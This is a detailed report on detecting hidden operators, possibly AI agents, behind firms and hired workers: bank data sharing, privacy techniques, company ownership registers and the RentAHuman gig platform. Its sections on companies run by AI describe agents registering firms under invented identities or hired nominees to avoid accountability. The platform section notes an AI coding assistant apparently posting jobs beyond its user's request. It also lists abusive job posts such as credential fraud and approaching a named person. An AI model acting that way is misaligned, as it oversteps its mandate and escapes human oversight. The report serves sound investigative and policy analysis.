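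Using the operator's data, anomaly detection found only 5 per cent of the accounts in the unfamiliar schemes, while the trained model found 31 per cent. A newer deep learning model raised the operator's average precision on unfamiliar schemes from 0.10 to 0.23, above the 0.19 it achieved with a bank's data. Seeing the whole payment system may therefore help most with crimes nobody has described yet, although 0.23 is less than half of what the same model scored on familiar schemes.

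The Hertha researchers simulated no business accounts or payments between businesses, so their results don't cover the three-firm example. The closest pattern they simulated was fan-out, where one account pays many others. It was among the patterns that the operator's scores helped most to detect. The operator did much worse on schemes that involved few accounts or mixed several payment methods. If the funder paid the three firms from abroad, the operator of a domestic system might have records of all three payrolls but not of the payments that connect them.

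### From simulated payments to real ones

In both projects, as in the IBM data, the researchers planted the crimes themselves. The Hertha team based its schemes on published reports and expert advice, so the results do not cover laundering that experts have not yet described. Neither project simulated people working for a hidden operator.

Aurora's laundering schemes also lasted 14 days at most, whereas a payroll can run for years. A longer run gives investigators more payments to examine, but regular payments look more like honest wages. Aurora's researchers also assumed that every institution fills in every field in the same format and that criminals don't change their methods. Real records have gaps and spelling variants, so someone would first have to work out that "Harbor Services LLC" at one bank and "Harbour Svcs" at another are the same firm. A matching mistake could hide the funder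 or make one appear where none exists.

The simulated data also came with correct labels, which real banks lack for any laundering they have missed. Hertha's report cites a Europol estimate that countries intercept and recover less than 2 per cent of illicit money. Hertha's best arrangement depends on banks reporting back what each investigation found, so missed cases would weaken it too.

Aurora's researchers called for trials with real payments, and the project's second phase is meant to lead to them. In summer 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub invited case studies of privacy techniques and planned an October workshop in Stockholm, according to its page *Project Aurora*, last updated that July. The Swedish parliament's finance committee (Finansutskottet) still listed Aurora as ongoing in its November 2025 report, *Finansiering av BIS Innovation Hub Nordic Centre*. The report also names some of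 those who had attended Aurora workshops, including the police, private banks, Mastercard and Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Neither the page nor the report contains detection results from real payments.

Swift has run its own trials with 13 banks, in which participants could check intelligence on suspicious accounts in real time. But these trials too used test transactions, over 10 million of them, according to AMLP Forum's *Swift with 13 global banks develop AI-driven privacy-focused tools*. Banks already use some shared systems against fraud. Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, surveys these systems, but the survey's sponsor, Nasdaq Verafin, sells software for detecting financial crime.

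### How banks can compare records without revealing them

In the three-firm example, each bank already has the funder's account number in its list of payers, so comparing lists would be enough to find the shared funder. The difficulty is doing this without showing each other the details of thousands of innocent customers. Several techniques could help, each with different drawbacks.

*Private set intersection* finds the entries that several lists have in common. One version works like this:

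1. Each bank scrambles the account numbers on its list with a secret key.
2. It passes the scrambled list to the next bank, which scrambles it again with its own key, until every list has been through all three banks.
3. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so the funder's account ends up as the same code on all three lists. The banks compare the codes and find the match.

No bank can read the other entries. The method loses no accuracy, but it finds only exact matches, so it would miss a funder who paid from three different accounts. The lists must also be sent between all the participants, which takes longer with every bank that joins. The tax office and the large card processors would match as well, because they pay firms at every bank. Aurora mentions this technique but does not test it.

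*Secure multi-party computation* lets banks calculate something together while each keeps its own figures secret. Suppose three banks want to know how much the funder paid in total. The first bank splits its $3,000 into three random-looking parts, such as 5,120, −870 and −1,250. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other banks, which split their own figures in the same way. Each bank then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to $9,000, and no bank has learned another's figure. The answer is exact, and adding figures this way is quick. Running a neural network is slower because it needs an enormous number of multiplications, most of which require the banks to exchange further messages.

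*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each bank encrypts its records and sends them to a central server for analysis, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Aurora's team first tried to protect all of its data this way. The encrypted payments were too large to handle even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, although the simulation was far smaller than a real payment network. The team then used the method only for account numbers and personal details.

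*Local differential privacy* needs much less computing. Each bank adds random noise to its figures before sharing them, so a payment of $200 might go out as $183 or $221. Over many payments the errors tend to cancel out, but any single figure is unreliable. Aurora's team used this for the payments themselves, alongside encryption for the identifiers. The pooled cross-border system found about 75 per cent of launderers with these protections and about 80 per cent without them, which suggests that they reduce detection by around five percentage points. The reduction might be larger for the three firms, because noise would hide that all 45 contractors receive exactly the same wage.

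*Federated learning* leaves each bank's records where they are. A central server sends every bank the same model, and each bank trains it on its own customers' records and returns only the adjustments. The server averages these into an improved model and sends it out for another round. The process takes many rounds of communication, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the original data from the adjustments. The bigger drawback is that each bank still applies the finished model only to its own records. Even with an excellent model, a bank might have only one ordinary payroll to examine. Aurora's team similarly found that joint training improved each institution's own detection but could miss links between launderers at different institutions.

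For Aurora's second phase, the BIS Innovation Hub also asked in its *Open call* for case studies of two other methods. A zero-knowledge proof lets a bank prove a statement, for instance that it has checked a customer's identity, without showing the documents. It can be slow to compute, and it proves only the statement someone thought to ask about. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor where software can decrypt and analyse pooled records without letting the machine's owner read them. It is comparatively fast and adds no noise, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker.

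Whichever method the banks choose, someone must be able to put a name to a flagged account before an investigation can start. The BIS Innovation Hub cautions that encrypted records may still count as personal data, because whoever has the key can link them back to a person. Privacy techniques can reduce how much the banks reveal, but the banks may still need legal permission to share records.

### When the law lets banks share

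Banks that share customer information without a clear legal basis risk breaking privacy or bank secrecy law, and a customer they wrongly name could sue for defamation. Banks must also avoid tipping off a customer who is under suspicion. Even so, between 55 and 66 per cent of the jurisdictions surveyed by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, use public-private partnerships to exchange information on actual cases, according to FinTech Global's *Why FATF says data silos are losing the fight on dirty money*.

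In the United States, banks share information with each other mainly under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and taking part is voluntary. Financial institutions that register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, may tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and the law protects them from being sued for it.

Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has given similar protection since January 2024. A bank can answer another firm's request for information that would help against economic crime. It can also warn other firms once it has decided to restrict or drop a customer because of the risk of such crime. Data protection law still applies.

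From 10 July 2027, a common European Union rule, Article 75 of Regulation 2024/1624, will allow banks to form information-sharing partnerships after their supervisors have checked the arrangements. Until then, national laws apply. Under the new rule, banks in a partnership will be able to exchange information about higher-risk customers and about customers whose risk they cannot judge without knowing more.

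Singapore has gone furthest towards a shared system. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened a platform called COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks. The banks can use it to request information and to warn each other once a customer shows enough of a defined set of warning signs. COSMIC began by covering the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The misuse of companies is closest to the three-firm example.

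Under all of these laws, a bank is expected to have some reason for concern before it shares anything. That is a difficulty for *risk discovery*, the search for threats that no one has flagged. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) presents private matching of records as a way to make this search possible. Three small payrolls would give the banks no reason for concern, and if the money and the work are lawful, the combined records might not either. Hertha's arrangement avoids part of the problem because the operator already has the payments, but the Hertha report does not examine the legal questions about using them for this purpose.

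A tip about one of the firms would make the search much easier. If a contractor told the police that his job seemed strange, the firm's bank could look up who funds it and ask the other banks about that account. Those two steps would connect all 45 contractors. Investigators would then have the name on the funder's account, though it might well be another company's. Hertha's report proposes a similar method for payment systems, tracing outwards from an account that investigators have already confirmed as criminal, but the project did not test it.

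## Can company ownership records reveal a firm run by an AI?

When a bank account is in a company's name, an investigator can search a register for the company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. In the European Union, this usually means someone with at least 25 per cent of the shares or votes, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), but it also covers anyone who controls the company in another way. A firm run by an AI may have no such person, or its registered owner may never have made a decision for it.

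Registers don't record who makes a company's decisions, so they can't directly reveal that an AI runs it. A search on Luna's shop would correctly lead to the people behind Andon Labs. The records are more useful for discovering that apparently separate companies are linked, or that a listed owner may be standing in for someone else.

### From filings to a graph

Suppose the three firms that paid 45 contractors had filed these invented details:

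| Firm | Name | Born | Address | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | Daniel Reyes | March 1988 | 14 Mill Lane | Director |
| Firm 2 | D. J. Reyes | March 1988 | Unit 6, 14 Mill Ln | Director |
| Firm 3 | Daniel Reyes | November 1961 | 80 Station Road | Shareholder |

A program that matched names exactly would join the first and third records, which belong to different people. It would miss the match between the first and second, which probably belong to the same man. Working out which records refer to the same person or company is called entity resolution, and it usually takes four steps:

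1. The program puts the records into one format, for instance by changing "Ln" to "Lane".
2. It sorts them into groups that share something, such as a surname and a year of birth, and compares records only within each group.
3. It scores each pair by how unlikely the resemblance would be between two strangers. A shared birth month counts for more than a shared first name, and a rare surname counts for more than a common one.
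4. It merges the pairs that score high enough.

The second step keeps the number of comparisons manageable. The British register lists about 14.7 million appointments of directors, owners and partners, according to figures in ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Comparing each appointment with every other would take about 108 trillion comparisons.

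After the merge, the program links people to the companies they direct or own, companies to their addresses, and parent companies to their subsidiaries. Multiplying the percentages along a chain of ownership gives an indirect stake. If Reyes owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 50 per cent of Firm 1, his stake in Firm 1 is 30 per cent, which is above the usual European threshold. If the holding company owns only 40 per cent of Firm 1, his stake is 24 per cent, which is below the threshold, so someone would have to notice that he controls the holding company.

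Merging two records by mistake can join two unrelated networks. Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, tried matching names in leaked offshore records and found that about a quarter of the apparent successes were spurious. When more than ten people shared a name, the search almost always found a match by coincidence.

Links can also go missing before any matching starts, because much of the information is in written notices rather than tables. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) tested a system that builds a graph from such notices. The system found 65 per cent of the companies mentioned in notices about other companies, and 93 per cent of those it extracted were correct. It might miss a hidden parent company mentioned once in a notice. It was much better at extracting people's names.

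### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Shared addresses are the easiest sign to search for. In the offshore leaks, a single address can link about 37,000 records. Such an address often belongs to a formation agent, which registers companies for clients and lets them use its office address. A covert operator and an honest first-time founder could easily use the same agent.

A program can allow for this by giving less weight to links that many companies share. One common formula, which Bingham also uses, divides 1 by the natural logarithm of the number of links. An address with two links counts for 1.44, and one with 37,000 counts for 0.10, about a fifteenth as much. But an operator who uses a busy agent also benefits, because the formula gives little weight to links through that agent.

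Shared directors are similarly ambiguous. Someone on the boards of two hundred companies may be lending out their name, or may be an accountant or an employee of a property group that puts each building in its own company.

Bursts of incorporation are more revealing when the new companies also resemble each other. In Britain, organised criminals have set up large numbers of tiny employers, known as mini umbrella companies, to claim tax reliefs meant for small businesses. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* quotes a court decision on one group of them, which "shared common attributes such as their location, postcodes, naming pattern and ownership". The original directors were British residents, who later resigned and were replaced. The scheme resembles a covert payroll more than most money laundering does, because each company existed to employ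 a few temporary workers. But formation agents also register batches of similar companies for resale, and a property developer may register twenty in a week, one for each building.

Circular ownership occurs when companies own each other. Andres Knobel, who leads beneficial ownership research at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, gives an example in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025). John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. He then transfers his shares in A to B. No human now appears in the ownership chain, although John still signs the contracts and runs the bank accounts. A program can find such a loop by following the ownership links until it returns to the company where it started. Large business groups sometimes hold shares in each other for ordinary commercial reasons, but they usually have outside shareholders as well.

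An owner who appears nowhere else in the records could be a stand-in, but this sign is nearly useless by itself because most people who start their first business also have only one company and no earlier filings.

Moody's, which sells company data, looks for seven signs that a company may be a shell, meaning a registered company with little or no business of its own. In November 2023, 19 million companies showed one of these signs, more than 900,000 showed at least two, 34,000 showed three, 162 showed four and six showed five. Requiring several signs makes the list much shorter, but the companies left on it are not necessarily guilty. Firms registered months apart, with different agents and directors, might show none of the signs even if one operator ran them all.

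### Tests of machine learning

*Using data analytics to distinguish legitimate and illegitimate shell companies* (2025) combined measurements from an ownership graph with a supervised model, using only public information. Its models classified between 88.17 and 97.85 per cent of companies correctly. Plushcap's *Using a hybrid technique to detect illicit activities in shell companies* describes what may be the same project, which used 800 British shell companies and labels based on known money-laundering cases.

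Accuracy on a small sample is weak evidence of how well a model would work on a whole register. If the best model made mistakes equally often on guilty and innocent companies, it would wrongly flag about 21,500 of every million innocent ones. Like the payment models, it could also miss a firm with lawful income.

In *Money Laundering and the Detection of Bad Entities*, Jofre (2024) studied more than 3 million firms in nine European countries. Measures of how opaque a firm's ownership was helped to predict whether the firm or its owners had faced sanctions or enforcement action. However, enforcement records cover only the firms that authorities caught, and opaque ownership may be part of what drew their attention.

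*Hidden owners.* Bingham tested whether a company's hidden owner can be identified from other connections in the offshore leaks published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which include the Panama and Paradise Papers. The leaks cover 814,344 companies and other entities, with 84,172 links labelled as connecting an entity to its beneficial owner. Bingham removed all of those links. For each one, a program then chose between the true owner and a decoy, so guessing would be right half the time. The decoy was another owner with a similar number of remaining links, and the program picked whichever had closer connections to the entity.

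| Owner's remaining links | Ownership links tested | True owner chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,303 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 32,614 | 55.9% |
| 2–3 | 29,542 | 66.5% |
| 4–7 | 3,417 | 74.8% |
| 8–15 | 881 | 78.1% |
| 16–40 | 239 | 76.4% |
| 41 or more | 176 | 95.5% |

About 94 per cent of the tests involved owners with three or fewer remaining links, and for them the program was right at most two-thirds of the time. To identify the right company, the program also needed links that led towards it. Links in the Pandora Papers rarely did, and the program did no better than chance there even for owners with 16 to 40 links.

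No model that uses only the graph can beat the 50 per cent in the first row. If two owners have no remaining links, swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so any such model must give both the same score. A graph neural network also scored exactly 50 per cent on these owners. The same reasoning applies to owners who have links but whose surroundings in the graph match those of other people. If 1,000 people have the same position in relation to a company, the chance of ranking the true owner first is at most one in 1,000.

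Names could break such ties, but 94.6 per cent of the owners without links had names that appeared nowhere else in the data. Reliable name matching helped with at most 0.7 per cent of the ownership links.

Bingham also shows that a test can easily exaggerate success. A program's score rose from 57.7 to 98.9 when the decoys were people already connected to the company, because it could choose the candidate with no connection. That is a reason to check how researchers chose their innocent examples before trusting a high score.

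An AI operator would be harder to find than these owners, because the true owner in Bingham's test was always one of the two candidates, and an AI would not be in the records at all. A program could at best find the people and firms that helped the AI. Bingham recommends concentrating on those intermediaries anyway. The busiest 1 per cent of them account for 62.7 per cent of the links between intermediaries and the companies they set up. If one formation agent had registered all three firms in the example, its files might contain the same email address or payment card for each.

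### Companies with no human behind them

In the August 2025 ACAMS Today article *AI, human accountability and company ownership*, Knobel considers the possibility that a company has no owner to find. He imagines someone asking an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell the shoes to check that they are appealing, and it needs a company to do that.

Many European countries let people register companies online, and in Estonia it can take less than two hours. The agent could submit an invented name and address with a fake picture of a passport. It could also buy a shelf company, which is a company someone registered in advance to sell. It might then open a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet in the same way. The person who asked for a shoe design might own no part of the business and know nothing about it.

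If an AI's company were registered to an invented person, disclosure rules would fail even if everyone enforced them. An investigator could follow the ownership chain to its end and find no real owner or director to sue or prosecute, and Knobel argues that the threat of prison would not deter the AI. The AI could also create hundreds of companies with limited liability, so each company's creditors could normally claim only what that company owned.

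The argument depends on a false identity getting past both the register and the bank. Knobel considers this plausible but does not test it. He calls the article exploratory and cites no confirmed case, though he thinks such companies may already exist without anyone having checked.

Knobel proposes requiring every company to have at least one human who accepts liability for it. That person would prove their identity in person, for instance at a police station or a bank. Countries could also require them to live in the country or have a licensed professional confirm that they exist. The check would be repeated whenever ownership changes, because otherwise an AI could buy a shelf company that had already passed. Knobel would also suspend remote company formation until there is a reliable way to tell real video from fake. Under the same rule, circular structures like John's would need a human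 who accepts liability.

Three months earlier, Knobel had proposed a different solution, which was to count anyone who benefits financially from an AI-controlled company as a beneficial owner. Colombia already takes benefits such as the right to dividends into account. Knobel's proposal could work well when a human uses an AI to make money and collects the profits. It fits a proxy network less well, because the people who most visibly benefit may be the workers receiving wages, and an AI acting for no one could spend everything on its own project and pay no dividends.

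### What the registers contain in late 2026

**United States.** The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to give FinCEN a central list of who owns millions of companies. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The exemption applies even to companies owned by foreigners, as Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026) points out. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. FinCEN also plans to delete the information that US persons have already reported.

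Banks still have to ask their company customers who owns them, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons*. An investigator with legal authority can therefore request the owner's name from a company's bank, but has no central list to search for other companies with the same owner. The Corporate Transparency Act remains in force, so a later administration could restore the reporting requirement, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*.

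**European Union.** A 2018 directive opened the ownership registers to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access in November 2022 on privacy grounds. A newer directive gave member states until 10 July 2026 to give three groups access. Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* lists these as public authorities, businesses such as banks that have anti-money-laundering duties, and people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and academics.

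Access to ownership registers depends on the country. In Ireland, a journalist still has to apply, and a successful applicant gets a certificate valid for three years, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*. The Czech register was still closed after the July deadline, and people with a legitimate interest had to ask a regional court each time, according to the Czech news report *Evidenci skutečných majitelů měla vláda znovu odemknout. Povinnost nesplnila* (2026).

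Even people with access may be unable to build a graph of company ownership. Transparency International EU lists fees and one-by-one downloads among the common obstacles. Despite these, a journalist can look up a company she already suspects, but searching for shared owners requires the whole register. In September 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against a Latvian law that let anyone download shareholders' details in bulk without identifying themselves (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24*, 2026). The case concerned shareholders rather than beneficial owners, but it makes open bulk data on beneficial owners look less likely too.

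**United Kingdom.** Anyone can search the British company register, run by Companies House. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, have had to verify their identity. Existing ones had a year to comply. By 11 November 2026, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements due with their annual filing, according to ABC Money. Companies House says it has prevented more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations, though that figure does not measure how many others got through.

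Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House* explains that each verified person receives a code that links all their roles. Companies House can use the code for much of its entity resolution (working out which records refer to the same person), but outsiders mostly can't, because people are supposed to keep their codes private. Companies that act as directors and the officers of companies that own other companies will not be checked until later, so a trail through the records can still end at a firm with no verified human behind it.

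| Place | What an outside researcher can see | What an official investigator can see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal ownership data | Foreign owners of foreign companies registered there, and names that banks have collected | No central list of who owns American companies |
| European Union | Beneficial owners, usually after an application | National registers | Outsiders can rarely search in bulk, and some countries are late in granting access |
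| United Kingdom | Directors and declared owners, most of them verified | The same, and potentially the links between one person's roles | Unverified people behind corporate directors and owners |

### The hired director

The British rules already resemble part of Knobel's remedy, since they require a verified human at incorporation and for each new director or significant owner. They are less strict because people can verify themselves online with a passport or driving licence. But the man in the storage-unit example, who signed a company's papers for $300, would pass even the strict version, because he is a real person with a passport and could visit a police station if required.

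Knobel recognises that an AI could hire a nominee, someone who lends their name to a company that another party controls. He notes that at least one human would then be involved, "even if only nominally". The remedy therefore deals with companies with nobody to hold liable, but it doesn't identify who is in charge. It may even make a covert firm look more trustworthy, because the firm's register entry would include a verified name.

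A paid director may also do very little after the identity check. People who file documents for British companies will not need to verify their identity until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan*, so an AI could handle the paperwork while the verified director only stays on the register.

Liability should make nominees harder to hire. A nominee who understands that he could be liable for the company's conduct may ask for much more than $300, or refuse. So far the penalties are small. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) reports that three directors received fines of between £80 and £307 in Britain's first convictions for identity verification offences, in September 2026. Those cases involved missed checks and late filings, and courts could punish someone who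 knowingly fronted for a criminal much more severely. A nominee who thinks he is helping an ordinary foreign start-up might not expect any penalty.

An operator with several companies also has to decide how often to use the same person. If one person directs three of the firms, entity resolution can connect them. If the operator hires three strangers instead, each may have no other link in the register, and Bingham's methods did no better than guessing in that situation. But three people would then know that someone they have never met paid them to become a director, and any of them might tell the police or a bank.

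Once an investigation starts, a director whose identity has been verified is far more useful than an invented one, because the police can find and question him. Even if he knows only the advert he answered and the account that paid him, the police can trace those to the job platform and the bank.

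## What can a gig platform tell about who is hiring?

Unlike a bank or a company register, a gig platform has the job post and usually the messages between client and worker. It can use these records to link jobs that the workers would see as unrelated. It is much harder to tell whether a person or an AI is deciding which jobs to post, even on a site built for AI agents.

### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

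RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his co-founder Patricia Tani designed it for jobs that an AI agent can't do without a body, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how hiring works:

1. A developer connects an agent to the site.
2. The agent searches worker profiles by location and hourly rate. It then messages one person or posts a bounty, an advert that anyone can answer.
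3. The platform holds the payment while the worker does the job.
4. The worker uploads proof, typically a photo with a time stamp or location.
5. The agent checks the proof and releases the payment, in cryptocurrency, through the payment firm Stripe or as platform credits.

Workers signed up much faster than jobs appeared. Two days after the launch, the site claimed over 73,000 workers, but Futurism could find only 83 profiles. By March, Becher counted more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 open bounties, and Tani said people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. RentAHuman's home page has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

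Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tried to get hired on RentAHuman. *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, by Wilkins, recounts that he asked for $20 an hour, then $5, and received no offers. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and never heard back. An agent accepted him for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, but the delivery turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up. His last job, putting up flyers, was also advertising. Rogers wrote in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) that he earned nothing.

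Some of the agents may have been partly or wholly human. Becher reports Rogers's impression that start-up founders were micromanaging bots that were supposed to act alone. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, retells an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Three people had claimed that a bot called Memeothy hired them through RentAHuman, but they told the newspaper that they had contacted the bot themselves, on another site, and that its slow replies suggested a person was writing them.

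According to the same blog post, a researcher named Christopher Helm downloaded the platform's unprotected data in February and found more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. Every profile showed zero bookings, which conflicts with Tani's figure of 5,500 jobs unless the count left out bounties. The account is second-hand, so the figures need caution, but it fits what Rogers found. A platform that advertises AI employers can attract people pretending to be AIs, which is the opposite of the problem that worries investigators.

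### Who posted the jobs

The most detailed study of the early posts is a preprint, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which covers all 303 bounties that were publicly visible on 20 February. The posts dated from the previous two weeks and offered 12,049 places for workers, because a single post can ask for hundreds of people. RentAHuman's home page showed the same number as its total of bounties, so the site's headline figures probably count places rather than jobs. Becher's figure of 11,300 may do so too.

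Each post carries an account code, and the first part of the code depends on how the client logged in. Mehta and Deshkumar used it to sort the posts:

| How the client posted | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through the website | 204 | 67.3% |
| With an API key, which lets any program send posts | 52 | 17.2% |
| Through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools | 47 | 15.5% |

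The last two rows cover the 99 posts (32.7 per cent) that came through programmatic channels. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as a lower bound because a program can also operate the website through a browser. The bound applies to the use of software, not to decisions by AI, since a person can write every word of an advert and send it with an API key. An MCP connection is better evidence that an AI model was involved, but the model may only have passed on its user's instructions.

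The label shown to workers didn't help identify who was hiring. RentAHuman marked 300 of the 303 posts as coming from a human, including, by Mehta and Deshkumar's count, all 99 that came through programmatic channels. It marked two of the remaining posts as "other" and one as "founder". The platform's own account codes contained better information about the client than the label did.

More posts carried an agent label by the end of May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised an actual task. Of these, 676 were labelled human, 72 agent or bot, and 31 "other". The agent-labelled listings came from only 20 display names, and half came from one name that also appeared on listings with a human label.

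Three-quarters of the agent-labelled listings asked for physical action, compared with 45 per cent of the human-labelled ones. This difference would be expected if AIs hire people mainly for physical tasks, but the agent-labelled group also contained far more field research, and YeckehZaare does not treat the difference as confirmed. Clients or platforms supply the labels, and nobody has checked them, so the difference may reflect who chose which label more than how AIs hire.

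### Three signs of automation

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for stronger evidence that software was doing the posting, and found three signs.

One account connected through MCP posted 20 jobs in a burst, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Across all programmatic posts, 41.8 per cent of the gaps between consecutive posts were under a minute, compared with 16.7 per cent on the website. Few people can write a new advert in 28 seconds, but a person could write 20 over an afternoon and have a simple script post them all at once.

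*Reused templates.* The researchers compared every pair of titles with a standard program that scores similarity from 0 to 1. It doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total length of both titles. "Call the library and confirm opening hours" and "Call the museum and confirm opening hours" share 35 characters and total 83, so they score 0.84. Grouping titles that scored above 0.7 produced 55 clusters of near-duplicates. An AI might well reuse templates like this, but so would a restaurant chain advertising the same job in twenty towns.

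*Return addresses.* Thirty-three posts, 13 of them from programmatic channels, contained outside web addresses. In one series, workers had to phone a public library, ask about its hours and submit the answer to an address where a program would collect it. Some of the addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which would have sent workers to their own computers, so probably nobody checked the post before it went up. Mehta and Deshkumar interpret these addresses as part of a system that sends out jobs and takes in the results without human review. But a programmer testing a new service could leave the same address in by mistake, and companies often use software to collect answers from people.

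The five busiest programmatic accounts each had at least two of the three signs. That makes it more likely that software was posting, but it is little help in working out who decided what to post, because a person could produce all three signs with one short script. The signs can also be absent when an AI is in charge. An agent like Luna, which needed two people for its shop, has no reason to publish twenty adverts in ten minutes.

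A few posts look more like an AI's own idea. One account, named Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot body, including the holes for its camera, and wrote the advert in the first person. Another, called Cursor Agent, posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a program for writing code. The user may not have known that the AI assistant was offering work to strangers. If so, the assistant was doing more than it was asked to do. The platform's records don't include their conversation, so only the user or the company that runs the assistant could confirm this.

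### What the posts asked for

Knowing what a client wants may be more useful than knowing what the client is. Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 posts separately, marked those that raised a security concern, and settled their 24 disagreements by discussion. They sorted the suspicious posts into six classes of abuse:

| Class | Posts | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email and phone accounts for the client |
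| Identity impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under a supplied profile |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to confirm its hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the client's link |

The preprint's summary gives a median price of $25 per worker for these services, but that is the median for all the posts except two joke posts priced at around a million dollars. The medians for the abusive classes range from $1 for following an account to $60 an hour for impersonation.

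Some of the classes mix serious requests with odd or harmless ones. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance posts belong to the series of phone calls to libraries, and another asked for photographs of a glacier with the location attached. The coders also gave the security-relevant label to a request to meet someone at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. But one post asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them, which is alarming whoever wrote it. A platform would want to stop that job and could reasonably let the library calls go ahead.

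Abuse did not depend on automation either. The preprint reprints two of the more clearly fraudulent adverts, for bulk email accounts and for the interview stand-in, and both were posted through the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar also cite older research, from long before AI agents could hire anyone, that classed about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com as abusive. Even by their own broadest count, the share on RentAHuman was about 17 per cent.

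These were all offers, and most of them probably led to no work. Workers had filled about 2.4 per cent of the places, according to the higher of two figures in the preprint. Of the 37 posts that clients had marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places.

### Can simple rules catch the bad posts?

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules, which match certain phrases or flag posts that offer many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 posts. The researchers counted 51 as abuse and one as a false positive, a precision of 98 per cent. They also report no misses among the posts they had marked as suspicious.

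The rules would probably do much worse on new posts, because the researchers wrote them after reading and labelling the same posts they used for testing. They argue that finishing the labels before writing the rules kept the two steps separate. But they also reviewed two borderline posts again after the rules had flagged them, and added both to the abuse count.

The number of abusive posts is also unclear. The six classes add up to 35 posts, but 51 flags count as true abuse, so at least 16 of these belong to no class. If only the 35 classified posts were abusive, about a third of the flags would be false positives. The gap may come from the rule about many places at a low price, which flagged 35 posts by itself. That rule could also flag a legitimate company that wants 200 people to test an app for $2 each.

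YeckehZaare's study compared simple keyword rules with careful reading of the listings. The rules looked for the proof that clients demand from workers, rather than for abuse. They found 82 per cent of the listings that involved physical action but only 10.4 per cent of those that asked workers to prove who they were. Clients can ask for identity in many different words, and the rules covered few of them.

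Rules of this kind are still worth having, because some of the posts were crude. Adverts asking for as many as a hundred accounts with shared passwords stayed up as long as their clients wanted, and some of the problem posts carried the platform's "certified" badge. The rules would catch many posts like these, whether a person or an AI wrote them. They would do little about the storage-unit job described earlier, because an advert for four hours of plugging in equipment contains nothing objectionable.

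A platform could learn more by examining all of a client's jobs together. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker, describes a hypothetical client who wants to track someone's daily movements. One worker confirms when the person leaves a building, a second photographs another address, and a third notes which car is parked at night. Each job looks harmless, and no worker learns about the other jobs.

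The lawyer doubts that anyone at the platform would see enough to understand the plan either. That may be true of how platforms work now, but the platform has all three job posts. If one account or card paid for them, a program could flag them together for a member of staff to review. The reviewer would not need to know whether the client was an AI. But she would also have to read through jobs from estate agents, insurers and market researchers, who send strangers to look at addresses every day.

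### North Korea's remote workers and their helpers

The interview stand-in on RentAHuman would have earned up to $1,800 for pretending to be someone else at work. The closest real example of a hidden operator working through hired people involves a similar deception. For years, North Korean programmers have taken remote jobs at American companies under false names and sent much of their pay to the North Korean government. Employers mail laptops to new employees' homes, so the programmers pay people in the United States to receive them.

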